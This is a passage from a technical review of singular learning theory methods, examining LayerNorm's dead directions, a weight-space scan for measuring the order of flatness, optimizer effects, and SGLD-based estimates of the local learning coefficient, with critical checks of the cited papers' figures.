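| Six RMSNorm models | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The table contradicts the abstract's claim that the eigenvalue along the predicted direction becomes about 1,000 times smaller. In the first block of the trained Pythia-70M, $u^T A u$ is 2.40 and the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is 0.00196, about 1,200 times smaller, so the smallest eigenvalue belongs to a different direction. The paper's main text places the deeper dead directions "along the same coordinate" in one passage and along a different coordinate in another.

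The identity explains where the 2.40 comes from. Shirodkar and Narayanan didn't centre the activations in this experiment. The activation along $u$ is always $u \cdot \beta$, so

$$u^T A u = (u \cdot \beta)^2,$$

which means that $u \cdot \beta$ is about 1.55 in absolute value. LayerNorm's bias normally starts at zero, so training raised the value along $u$ from zero to 2.40 by changing the bias. The variance along $u$ was zero before training and is still zero.

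Before training, both the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ and $u^T A u$ should be exactly zero, so the ratio compares two rounding errors. This is why four of the medians are negative, which would be impossible in exact arithmetic because $\lambda_{\min}(A)$ can never exceed $u^T A u$. After training, $\Delta$ is also close to 1 for the RMSNorm models, even though $\gamma^{-1}$ has no special role in them. Almost any direction would give a value close to 1 if the eigenvalues of $A$ span several orders of magnitude.

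The direction with the smallest eigenvalue need not even be very different from $u$. Suppose that there are only two activations: one that always equals 1.55, and one with mean 35 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2.40 & 54.25 \\ 54.25 & 1226 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00196, as in Pythia-70M, but the corresponding direction is only 2.5 degrees from the constant activation. The slight tilt cancels the mean. Shirodkar and Narayanan leave open what the smallest direction is in the trained models.

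The table therefore isn't good evidence that training created new dead directions. A better comparison would use centred activations, exclude the direction $\gamma^{-1}$, and track the smallest remaining eigenvalue relative to the largest.

### How much of the degeneracy does this cover?

LayerNorm's constant direction accounts for a small part of a transformer's degeneracy. Take the GPT-2-shaped model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and give every layer a bias. In each block, one norm feeds 2,304 query, key and value outputs, and another feeds 3,072 hidden units. Each output contributes one dead direction, which makes

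$$12 \cdot (2{,}304 + 3{,}072) = 64{,}512$$

in total, or one for every 1,317 weights in the blocks' matrices. The attention symmetries of the same model contribute 1,179,648.

Mean subtraction also creates dead directions in the matrices before a norm. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that mean subtraction removes the part of the input that lies along the uniform vector. If every later layer receives the token's vector through a LayerNorm, adding the same number to all entries of that vector has no effect. We can therefore add the same row vector to every row of a matrix that writes to the token's vector without changing the network's output. In the example, the attention output matrices, the second feedforward matrices and their biases have 46,104 such directions, which we can write down without knowing $\gamma$.

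These directions, like other architectural dead directions, don't distinguish one trained network from another. Duplicated units, spare rank and inactive ReLUs do distinguish trained networks, but only some of them are visible in the weights.

The LayerNorm direction is useful for checking measurements. If the centred activations after a LayerNorm vary along $\gamma^{-1}$ by more than rounding error, the code or the numerical precision is at fault. Shirodkar and Narayanan also suggest excluding the direction when choosing where to place low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a pretrained model to fine-tune it with less compute and memory. An adapter that reads only the activation along $\gamma^{-1}$ receives the same value on every input, so it can only learn a bias.

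## Can the order of flatness be measured in a trained network?

The order $k$ of a dead direction determines how fast $u^T F u$ grows as the weights move away from the singular point. *Measuring Dead Directions*, which Shirodkar posted in July 2026, uses this relationship to measure $k$ in a single trained network, without sampling or a record of the training run. The method works well on structures whose order he knew in advance, but whether it can identify a singularity in a network where the answer is unknown is much less certain.

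### How the scan works

The procedure has six steps:

1. For each layer, compute the activation matrix $A$ and the gradient matrix $G$, and take the dying direction from whichever of them separates it more clearly.
2. Combine the layers' directions into one unit vector $u$ in weight space. For a single hidden layer with dying direction $h$, this means changing the incoming matrix along $h a^T$ and the outgoing matrix along $c h^T$ at the same time, where $a$ and $c$ are unit vectors.
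3. Keep the trained weights $w_0$ fixed as a starting point and compute $u^T F(w_0 + tu)\,u$ at 16 distances $t$ between 0.01 and 0.5.
4. Plot the results against $t$ with both axes logarithmic.
5. Find the stretch of the plot that a straight line fits best, and require an $r^2$ (the share of the variation that the line explains) above 0.95.
6. If the line's slope is $\alpha$, the order is $k = 1 + \alpha/2$.

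The third step computes $u^T F u$ without forming the Fisher matrix $F$. Shirodkar shifts the weights slightly forwards and backwards along $u$ and records how fast each logit changes. For a classifier, $u^T F u$ is the variance of these rates across the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities and averaged over the examples. One scan of an eight-layer transformer took 18 seconds.

The fifth step is necessary because the nominated direction is never exactly right. Suppose a model has two Gaussian outputs with means $\theta_1^2$ and $\theta_2$, and both true means are zero. The $\theta_1$ direction has order 2 and the $\theta_2$ direction is regular. If $u$ is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from the $\theta_1$ direction, then

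$$u^T F(tu)\,u \approx 0.01 + 4t^2.$$

The constant comes from the small component along $\theta_2$. Below $t = 0.05$ the constant is the larger term, so the plot flattens and the direction looks regular. The slope approaches 2 only at larger $t$. Flatter directions are more sensitive to the same error. If the first mean were $\theta_1^3$, the constant would be the larger term up to about $t = 0.18$, leaving little of the scan usable.

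Shirodkar's estimate of this effect is too optimistic. A direction whose cosine with the true one is $1 - \varepsilon$ has a stray component of size about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, not $\varepsilon$ as he assumes. At a cosine of 0.999, the stray component is therefore 0.045 instead of 0.001. For an order-2 direction, the corrupted stretch then extends to roughly $t = 0.045$, well inside the range of the scan.

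Large distances cause a different problem, because higher powers of $t$ start to matter. The usable window lies between the two extremes. Shirodkar sensibly selects it by how well the line fits, without using the expected order. But the $r^2$ threshold is lenient. In the example, a line fitted between $t = 0.05$ and $t = 0.5$ has an $r^2$ of 0.99 and gives $k = 1.86$. He therefore also checks whether the slope stays steady across the window.

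### Can the scan tell a symmetry from a singularity?

A symmetry that moves the weights in a straight line is easy to recognize, because $u^T F u$ stays at zero along the whole scan. Most attention symmetries are curved, so a scan along the tangent gives $k = 2$, the same as for a dead GELU or ReLU unit.

To separate the two cases, Shirodkar compares the largest value of $u^T F u$ in the scan with the value for a live direction in the same part of the network. If the largest value in the scan is several orders of magnitude smaller, he classifies the direction as a symmetry.

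This rule can fail even in a very small network. Take two ReLU units with one input and one output. The first has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 10, and both weights of the second are zero. Now make two separate scans:

- For the first unit, raise one weight and lower the other by $t/\sqrt2$. Their product becomes $100 - t^2/2$.
- For the second unit, raise both weights by $t/\sqrt2$. Their product becomes $t^2/2$.

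The output changes in the two cases differ only in sign, so $K$ and $u^T F u$ are identical at every distance in the scan. No threshold on their magnitude can therefore separate the first direction, which is the tangent of a rescaling symmetry, from the second, which leaves the set of optimal weights.

A more reliable check is to follow the symmetry's curve. For the first unit, this means multiplying one weight by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$, which doesn't change the predictions at all. We can also remove the known tangent vectors from a candidate direction before scanning it. Both methods work only for symmetries we already know.

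### Tests with a known answer

Shirodkar first tested the scan on networks whose activation function or depth fixes the order of flatness in advance. He set the relevant weights by hand in some networks and trained the others. In the trained cases, weight decay deactivated spare channels of a convolutional network, or gradient descent drove one direction of the product of a deep linear network's weight matrices to zero within machine precision.

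| Structure | Expected $k$ | Measured $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed dead unit: GELU, squared ReLU, cubed ReLU | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Trained linear network of depth 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3.00, 4.02, 5.07 |
| Constructed dead channel: ReLU, squared ReLU, GELU | 2, 3, 2 | 2.00, 3.00, 2.14 |
| Trained dead channel: ReLU, squared ReLU, GELU | 2, 3, 2 | 2.00, 3.00, 2.00 |
| Constructed duplicate units, incoming weights moved apart | 2 | 2 |

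The linear networks are the most convincing of these because they have no activation function that could produce the result. They also show that the method isn't limited to dead units. But each measured order describes only one line through weight space, so it doesn't by itself give that direction's contribution to the learning coefficient $\lambda$.

For ReLU and its powers, however, a correct reading doesn't prove that the network is at a singular point. Take a squared-ReLU unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 0.005. It is nearly dead, but $u^T F u$ is above zero at the starting weights. If we raise both weights by $t/\sqrt2$, the unit's contribution is proportional to

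$$\left(0.005 + \tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\right)^3.$$

Between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$ the slope of the plot is about 3.87, which gives $k = 2.93$. Once $t$ is much larger than the original weights, the contribution grows as the cube of $t$ wherever the scan started. The scan therefore measures the shape of the loss at distances of about 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the order in Watanabe's theory describes the limit of zero distance. The shape at finite distances may be more useful in practice, and Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar argument for measuring complexity at a finite tolerance.

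Shirodkar also uses $k$ to predict the singular fluctuation $\nu$, which in Watanabe's theory measures how much the log-likelihood varies across plausible weights and helps determine the gap between training and test error. In simulations with one isolated dead direction, his results matched the predicted values of about 0.173 for $k = 2$ and 0.278 for $k = 3$ to within a few percent. The dead direction's contribution shrank when another weight could produce a similar change in the output, and he expects the same in trained networks.

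### Transformers and vision models

The next tests used transformers that learned modular arithmetic and began to generalize long after fitting their training data. Two differed only in their activation function. With squared ReLU, the dead directions lined up with individual hidden units, and a scan along one unit gave 2.99. With GELU they didn't, so a scan along a single coordinate gave 1.29. A scan along the direction built from $A$ and $G$ gave about 2, as expected.

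The GELU result also held for modular multiplication, where Shirodkar measured 1.99. In larger transformers, averages over three seeds and three blocks were $2.81 \pm 0.18$ for squared ReLU and $1.97 \pm 0.06$ for GELU. He describes the smaller and larger networks as having widths of 8 and 24, but these numbers must be depths, because a network of width 8 would have only 32 hidden units per block and he counts more than 500 dead directions in one block.

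He then trained six-block vision transformers from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet, with two strengths of weight decay and three seeds for each setting:

| Activation | Weight decay | Expected $k$ | Measured $k$ | Dead directions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ReLU | 0.1 | 3 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2 |
| GELU | 0.1 | 2 | 2.02 | 14 |
| GELU | 0.2 | 2 | 2.03 | 100 |

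The orders agree closely with the predictions. The number of dead directions varies much more, and for squared ReLU it is tiny for a block with 1,024 hidden units. Shirodkar reports in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that a squared-ReLU network of the same design, trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.1, kept nearly all its spare units. Nearly dead units could explain both results, since a scan can't distinguish them from exactly dead ones.

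In contrast, Shirodkar found no dead units in a pretrained vision transformer, a DINOv2 model that he had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 (a set of small images). In each of its 12 blocks, even the unit with the smallest weights had a combined norm of at least 0.44 times the median. The only dead directions he identified were symmetries of attention and the direction that LayerNorm holds constant.

The scan gave the misleading slope of 2 for the attention symmetries, but $u^T F u$ was much smaller along them than along a live direction, by a factor of a million in the query–key case and about 20,000 in the value–output case. This model had no dead units to compare with the symmetries, so the test doesn't show that magnitude separates curved symmetries from singularities.

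The LayerNorm direction was less clearly flat. Its $u^T F u$ was 25,000 times smaller than that of a live direction in the first block, 10,000 times smaller in the seventh, and only 50 times smaller in the last. By Shirodkar's thresholds, the last value is "near-dead" and not a symmetry. The algebra of LayerNorm shows that the direction is exactly flat only if the next layer's bias changes too.

### How the optimizer and label noise matter

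To isolate the optimizer's effect, Shirodkar trained a small squared-ReLU network with 64 hidden units to imitate a network with four, so weight decay could remove the spare units. He repeated the training after adding random noise to the targets.

| Optimizer | Order with exact targets | Result with noisy targets |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.00 | Dead units remain, order 3 |
| Adam | 3.00 | Dead units mostly remain, order 3 |
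| AdamW | 2.99 | No dead units, no valid order |
| RMSProp | 2.98, but no dead unit | Still about 3, still no dead unit |

The noise gives spare units something to fit. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW divide each weight's gradient by its typical size, which turns even a small gradient from noise into a full-sized step. At the lowest noise level tested, networks trained with AdamW no longer had dead units. Adam probably kept most of them because it adds weight decay to the gradient, so the division amplifies the decay too, whereas AdamW applies the decay separately.

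In networks trained with RMSProp, the scan gave an order of almost exactly 3, as expected at a singularity, even though there was no singularity. Changing only the incoming or only the outgoing weights of a dead unit has no effect on the output. The same kind of change did affect the output of the RMSProp networks, so no unit was dead. The scan therefore needs to be combined with this one-sided test.

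In the eight-layer transformers, whether Shirodkar could measure an order depended on the optimizer. He scanned eight candidate directions in one block for each of three seeds. Standard Muon, which adjusts each matrix update so that its singular values are nearly equal, gave no usable order in any of the 24 scans. A variant that equalizes the singular values more precisely gave an order close to 3 in 23 of them. With a correction for attention's rotation symmetry added, this variant gave an order close to 3 in 22 scans.

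The more precise update therefore accounts for the readable structure, and respecting the symmetry added nothing measurable. This revises Shirodkar's conclusion in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that the symmetry correction aligned dead directions to individual units. In the later comparison, the more precise update raised the alignment score from 0.50 to 0.69, and adding the symmetry correction raised it only to 0.70.

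The counts of dead directions are harder to reconcile, because Shirodkar uses two methods that define "dead" differently and rank the optimizers in opposite order. In the scanned block, Shirodkar counts 9 to 32 dead directions for standard Muon and 606 to 809 for the variant without the symmetry correction. A separate census of whole networks of this kind, in the same paper, finds 508 to 721 dead units with standard Muon and 17 to 106 with the symmetry-respecting version.

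Another experiment compared seven optimizers on a one-block transformer with squared ReLU, where a dead unit should have order 3. The measured order was 3.0 with SGD and two versions of AdamW, but between 1.9 and 2.0 with three versions of Muon. Shirodkar attributes the lower value to weight decay and a dead input, but one of the three Muon versions had no added weight decay. The seventh optimizer, DDCAdam, gave no order. It had shrunk the LayerNorm scale before the hidden layer to $3 \times 10^{-9}$, so the hidden layer received practically the same input for every example.

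These results weaken Shirodkar's claim that the scan never returns a wrong order. He accepts a reading only if it matches the predicted order. He classes a lower reading as a contaminated direction and a higher one as a crossing of several sets of optimal weights. His rules therefore exclude wrong orders partly by definition, and they protect much less against errors in a network whose order nobody can predict.

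### Measuring the order during training

Instead of moving the weights artificially, we could watch $F$ shrink as training approaches a singular minimum. Shirodkar proposed this first, in *Dead Directions*. The method needs the distance to the minimum, because the number of training steps is not a substitute. Take the model with $K = \theta^{2k}/2$ and $F = k^2\theta^{2k-2}$. Gradient descent with very small steps follows $\dot\theta = -k\,\theta^{2k-1}$, and after a long time $\tau$ the solution gives

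$$F \approx \frac{k}{2(k-1)\,\tau} \qquad \text{for } k \geq 2.$$

$F$ falls as $1/\tau$ regardless of the order, because training also takes longer to approach a flatter minimum. This fits Shirodkar's finding that the decay of the smallest singular value over training steps distinguished order 2 from order 3 with close to chance accuracy.

Shirodkar and Narayanan had more success in a network trained with SGD on the parity task. They used the smallest singular value of the activations to measure distance and found a slope of $2.06 \pm 0.20$ in four of five runs, compared with a theoretical value of 2. From before the network learned the task until after, the singular value fell by about seven orders of magnitude and the Fisher term by about 14. Their prediction for the rate failed for a transformer trained with AdamW and cross-entropy.

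One reason is that Adam drifts along symmetries. The gradient is perpendicular to a symmetry, so a small SGD step hardly moves along it. In the two-weight network at $(2, \tfrac12)$, for example, the gradient is proportional to $(\tfrac12, 2)$ and the symmetry's tangent is $(2, -\tfrac12)$, so their inner product is zero. Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, which changes the direction to $(1, 1)$. Its inner product with the tangent is 1.5, so the step moves partly along the symmetry.

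This drift doesn't change the predictions, but it adds movement unrelated to the loss to any measured distance. Shirodkar designed DDCAdam to prevent it. The optimizer splits each gradient into a part along the known symmetries and a part perpendicular to them. It applies Adam's scaling to the perpendicular part, then removes any component along the symmetries that the scaling introduced. The part along a symmetry either gets one common scale for each dimension of the symmetry or gets no update.

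The correction works as intended in a linear model with 64 pairs of weights. The logarithm of the ratio between paired weights drifted by about 9.5 with AdamW and by $3 \times 10^{-6}$ with DDCAdam. It drifted by about 3.75 with SGD because plain gradient descent conserves the difference of the squared weights, not their ratio. A separate scan from the dead point gave order 2.000 for all three optimizers, because the model fixes the order there and the optimizer affects only how training approaches that point.

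The main test used a 12-layer language model with about 75 million parameters, trained for roughly 24 passes over 10 million tokens. Shirodkar tracked 65 combinations of a layer and a measured quantity, such as the smallest Fisher eigenvalue. He reports a readable rate in 32 of them with DDCAdam and in 7 with AdamW.

The paper's main text and appendix disagree about what these figures count. The main text says that 32 quantities reached the regime where a power law holds. The appendix says that 32 were falling, names only the output layer as having reached that regime, and says that none reached it with AdamW. The figure of 32 is therefore better evidence that these quantities moved in the predicted direction than that 32 orders were measured.

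It is also doubtful that the DDCAdam model was approaching a perfect fit, which the theory requires. Its training loss was about 4.6, compared with about 1.3 for AdamW. Its validation loss was lower, 5.25 against 7.17, because it memorized less. A network can lose capacity without approaching a singular minimum, and falling eigenvalues alone don't show whether it is approaching one.

### Do pretrained language models sit at singular minima?

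The scan can't search weight space by itself, because a random direction almost always has some regular component and gives $k = 1$. Another method has to supply the directions to measure. Shirodkar reports that he had a way to find candidate directions for dead attention heads and for dead experts in mixture-of-experts models, but found no clean example of either to scan.

The scan also works only after a singularity has formed. In one eight-layer transformer, the number of dead directions in a block grew from 188 to 562 as the network began to generalize, while the measured order stayed near 3. Before such compression begins, there is no order to measure. Shirodkar says ordinary language-model pretraining is mostly in this earlier phase.

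A month earlier, Shirodkar and Narayanan had opened their LayerNorm paper by stating that pretrained transformers "sit near singular minima of the loss". The conflict is partly about definitions. A transformer's symmetries make its Fisher matrix degenerate at all weights, so any minimum it reaches is singular in that sense. The open question is whether pretraining also creates dead directions of finite order, such as those from dead units.

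Neither paper establishes whether the order of flatness can be measured in a trained network. The LayerNorm paper relies mainly on activation measurements, which don't determine how $K$ behaves in weight space. In Pythia-1B, the smallest singular value of the activations was lowest at the start of training and higher in mature checkpoints. By the July paper's criterion, a rising value means that no singularity has formed. But that criterion isn't conclusive, because the vectors passed between blocks can vary in every direction even when some hidden units inside a block are dead.

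The July paper applies the scan to transformers that learned modular arithmetic or classified images, but not to a pretrained language model. Many of the transformers with readable dead directions used an optimizer that Shirodkar developed. He and Narayanan also ran all the tests described here. An independent test on the hidden layers of a public language model, with the one-sided check for dead units, would provide much stronger evidence about pretraining.

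## What does sampling around a trained network measure?

A scan needs a candidate direction, and even a correct order $k$ doesn't determine how much that direction contributes to the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Sampling avoids both problems. We let the weights move randomly around the trained network, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. The rise is smaller when more of the nearby weight settings are almost optimal. The average rise gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is $\lambda$ for the neighbourhood of one trained set of weights.

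### From an average loss to λ

Lau and colleagues draw weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly low loss attracts the samples. A value of 1 corresponds to ordinary Bayesian inference, and smaller values let the samples spread further. The term with $\gamma$ keeps them close to $w^*$. The estimator is the mean rise in loss multiplied by $n\beta$:

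$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The factor $n\beta$ follows from the way volume grows. If the multiplicity $m$ is 1, the volume of weights whose loss rises by less than $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so the volume at a rise of about $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, the mean rise is

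$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

With a single weight, we can check this directly. If the loss rises as $w^{2k}$, integration by parts gives

$$\int e^{-n\beta w^{2k}}dw = 2k\,n\beta\int w^{2k}\,e^{-n\beta w^{2k}}dw,$$

so the mean of $w^{2k}$ is $1/(2k\,n\beta)$ and the estimate is $1/(2k)$. A loss of $w^2$ gives $\tfrac12$ and a loss of $w^4$ gives $\tfrac14$. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the result, so the estimate depends on how the loss grows and not on how steep it is.

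Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\ln n$. Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average of $nL_n$ matches the free energy to leading order. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from the free energy leaves about $\lambda \ln n$, and dividing by $\ln n$ gives the same estimator. Watanabe's theorem assumes a neighbourhood with a hard boundary, which the $\gamma$ term approximates. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the result is the same for suitable $\gamma$.

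If $m$ is above 1, the estimate is too low by about $(m-1)/\ln(n\beta)$. For the two-weight network at the origin, where $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$, a perfect sampler with a million examples and $\gamma = 1$ would give 0.42. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also gives the bias as proportional to $1/\ln(n\beta)$. Raising $n\beta$ reduces the bias, but the samples then move less and the estimate gets noisier. If $n\beta$ is too small, the samples may cross into another basin.

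The localisation term introduces a larger error. In a regular direction where the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue $h$, a perfect sampler would find a contribution of

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

instead of $\tfrac12$. For a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400. With $\gamma = 1$, an eigenvalue of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ therefore contributes $\tfrac14$, the same as a dead direction of order 2. For the regular polynomial model with 10 coefficients, whose exact $\lambda$ is 5, the estimate would be about 2.6. The estimator measures complexity at a finite tolerance, at which very sloppy directions count as dead.

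### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Exact samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which replaces it with the gradient on a small batch and adds random noise:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The batch losses that the algorithm already computes also give an estimate of the mean loss.

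The table gives the settings that Lau and colleagues used for their largest deep linear networks, with about 100 million weights and a million examples.

| Setting | Value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | Chain stops before equilibrium, estimate too low | Estimate too high, or chain diverges |
| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | $1/\ln n \approx 0.072$ | Samples may leave the basin | Little movement, noisy estimate |
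| Localisation $\gamma$ | 1 | Chain may wander to lower loss | Pull towards $w^*$ swamps the loss |
| Chain length | 50,000 steps | Estimate too low | Wasted computation |
| Discarded first part ("burn-in") | 90% | Estimate too low | Few samples left |
| Batch size | 500 | Noisy gradients | More computation per step |

A quadratic direction shows why the step size matters most. Let $a = n\beta h + \gamma$ be the total strength of the pull back towards $w^*$. An exact sampler would give the weight a variance of $1/a$, but with full gradients the update above gives

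$$\frac{1}{a\,(1 - \eta a/4)}.$$

At $\eta a = 1$, the direction's contribution is a third too high. At $\eta a = 2$ it is twice the correct value, and at $\eta a = 4$ the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, while flat directions need many steps to reach equilibrium.

In the configuration above, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain takes a random walk. After 50,000 steps it has typically moved by $\sqrt{50{,}000 \cdot 2 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 0.03$, although $\gamma = 1$ would eventually let it spread to about 1. So the chain length and step size determine how far the samples explore here, and $\gamma$ hardly matters. For a small language model, Lau and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$, $\gamma = 100$ and chains of 200 steps. Without $\gamma$, an unconstrained weight could move by about 0.45 in that many steps, but $\gamma$ limits it to about 0.1. In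 *From Global to Local*, a benchmark of samplers, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) consider it a central open problem to understand what determines the region a chain effectively explores.

To choose $\eta$, Lau and colleagues recommend a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an exact sampler that rejects some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. They compute the probability that MALA would accept each SGLD step and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. An average below this range means the numerical errors are large, so the step size should be reduced. Their guide mistakenly says to increase it.

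### Tests against known values

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The samplers gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. SGLD's use of small batches therefore did not visibly harm the estimates, but both samplers ran at the same temperature, so they could share a bias.

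Deep linear networks provide a stronger test because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact learning coefficients. Furman and Lau generated random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the estimates followed the theoretical values over the whole range. The estimates also followed the theoretical values when they first trained each network by SGD instead of starting from an exact solution. Some sampling chains diverged because all networks in a size class shared the same settings.

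Furman and Lau also tested whether rescaling a ReLU network without changing its function affects the estimate. The estimate stayed constant as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. They multiplied each layer's steps by an amount calculated from the known scaling factor, because plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any exact solution, but a randomly chosen solution can have a higher one, such as 30 instead of 29 in the earlier linear network with five hidden units. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this weakens the comparison with the formula.

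The benchmark uses two kinds of solution whose LLC can be calculated exactly. "Special" weights are the most degenerate solutions, and "generic" weights are usually less degenerate. Both are built from matrices of zeros and ones, and a random change of basis then hides this structure without changing the LLC. For generic weights, calculating the LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits those tests to networks with about 10,000 weights. The tests on special weights go up to 100 million.

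They compared five samplers on 100 problems, each with a single chain of 50,000 steps. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size for each weight to its recent gradients, while SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum. In the small networks, where both kinds of weights were available, the results were:

| Sampler | Generic weights | Special weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | Consistently too high | At most slightly too high |
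| SGHMC, SGNHT | Accurate | Similarly accurate |

Every sampler's estimates varied more at special weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland plot the size of the errors but don't tabulate it, and they have no explanation for the overestimates. A larger step size didn't correct SGLD's underestimates and caused more chains to fail.

In networks with a million or more weights, which were tested only at special settings of those weights, the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers and better at ranking networks by their true LLC. SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. The adaptive samplers' lead was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million.

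Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that $\lambda$ in these networks always equals half the local codimension, which is the dimension of the whole weight space minus that of the set of optimal weights. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on $\lambda$. For a loss of $w^4$, the codimension is 1 but $\lambda = \tfrac14$. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a sampler can measure extra flatness, such as that of two duplicated tanh units.

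*Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) provides more exact values and suggests testing the SGLD estimator against them. For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani's upper bounds can partly check estimates, because an estimate well above the bound must be wrong. Furman and Lau acknowledge that accuracy in linear networks doesn't establish accuracy in nonlinear ones.

### Signs of failure and dependence on settings

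A negative estimate is a sign of failure, since $\lambda$ can't be negative. It means the average loss of the samples was lower than the loss at the starting point. Either training had not reached a minimum, or the chain moved to a lower one. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger $\gamma$ can prevent this, but they also make the chain explore less of the neighbourhood. If the loss is still rising slowly at the end of a chain, the estimate is probably too low.

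Sudden spikes in the loss, or numbers too large for the computer to represent, mean the chain has diverged. Degenerate minima make this more likely because the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance from the minimum. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the gradient part of an SGLD step is $-2\eta\,n\beta\,w^3$. Once $w^2$ exceeds $1/(\eta\,n\beta)$, each step overshoots to a point further out on the other side of the minimum. The noise can eventually carry a chain past this distance, however small the step size.

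Hitchcock and Hoogland show that existing proofs that SGLD converges assume no such growth, so they don't apply to linear networks with two or more layers. A chain can still give a good estimate before it diverges, but no theorem yet guarantees this. RMSPropSGLD fails conspicuously when its steps are too large, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

Shirodkar's attempts to run SGLD on a transformer with squared ReLU illustrate several of these problems. After searching 25 combinations of settings, he estimated an LLC of $116.7 \pm 2.2$ for the whole network. With fixed settings, the estimate for a GELU version was $157 \pm 57$, and the chains disagreed. The estimate for a single dead unit was negative. A unit that contributes $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$ raises the mean loss by only $7 \times 10^{-6}$ when $n\beta$ is 72,400, so a slightly imperfect minimum can hide this increase.

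His estimate for one block of the squared-ReLU network, with all other weights frozen, was $147 \pm 2$, which is higher than for the whole network. In a quadratic basin, with the same settings, freezing weights can only lower the estimate, so at least one of the two figures probably reflects the settings more than the network. The small error bars don't reflect this problem, because they measure only how well repeated chains agree.

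*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) makes the general objection that SGLD has no convergence guarantee, and that without known values to compare against, convergence is hard to judge and choosing settings can take a lot of work. Its exact alternative works only for models with two parameters.

Lau and colleagues reply that relative values can be informative even when absolute ones aren't. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they chose settings in a calibration run and kept them fixed for all the networks in a comparison. They removed the few negative or diverging results by hand.

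This is a reasonable reply as long as the bias is similar in all the networks. In the benchmark, the bias depended on degeneracy, but in a direction that preserves the ranking. SGLD underestimated the LLC of the most degenerate solutions, and the adaptive samplers overestimated it for the less degenerate ones, so both would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. These measurements are therefore more reliable evidence that the LLC fell than of how much it fell.

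Absolute LLC values need more caution. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, compared with about 930,000 for a regular model of that size. But they ran their chains for only 400 steps, with $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 100$. With these settings, a regular direction with a Fisher eigenvalue of 0.01 adds less than 0.1 to the estimate, although it contributes $\tfrac12$ to the true value. The short chains and strong localisation therefore partly explain the low estimate.

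Sampling may also measure a neighbouring point instead of its starting point. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that SGLD is pulled along the set of minima towards its more singular parts, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. A chain that starts at an ordinary solution could drift to a more degenerate one and underestimate the LLC. The analysis doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't smooth enough.

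### Measuring the volume directly

The LLC describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks, not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself at a chosen tolerance. They pick a random direction $u$ and search for the distance $r(u)$ at which the KL divergence from the original network reaches a cut-off, usually 0.01. In $d$ dimensions, the volume is

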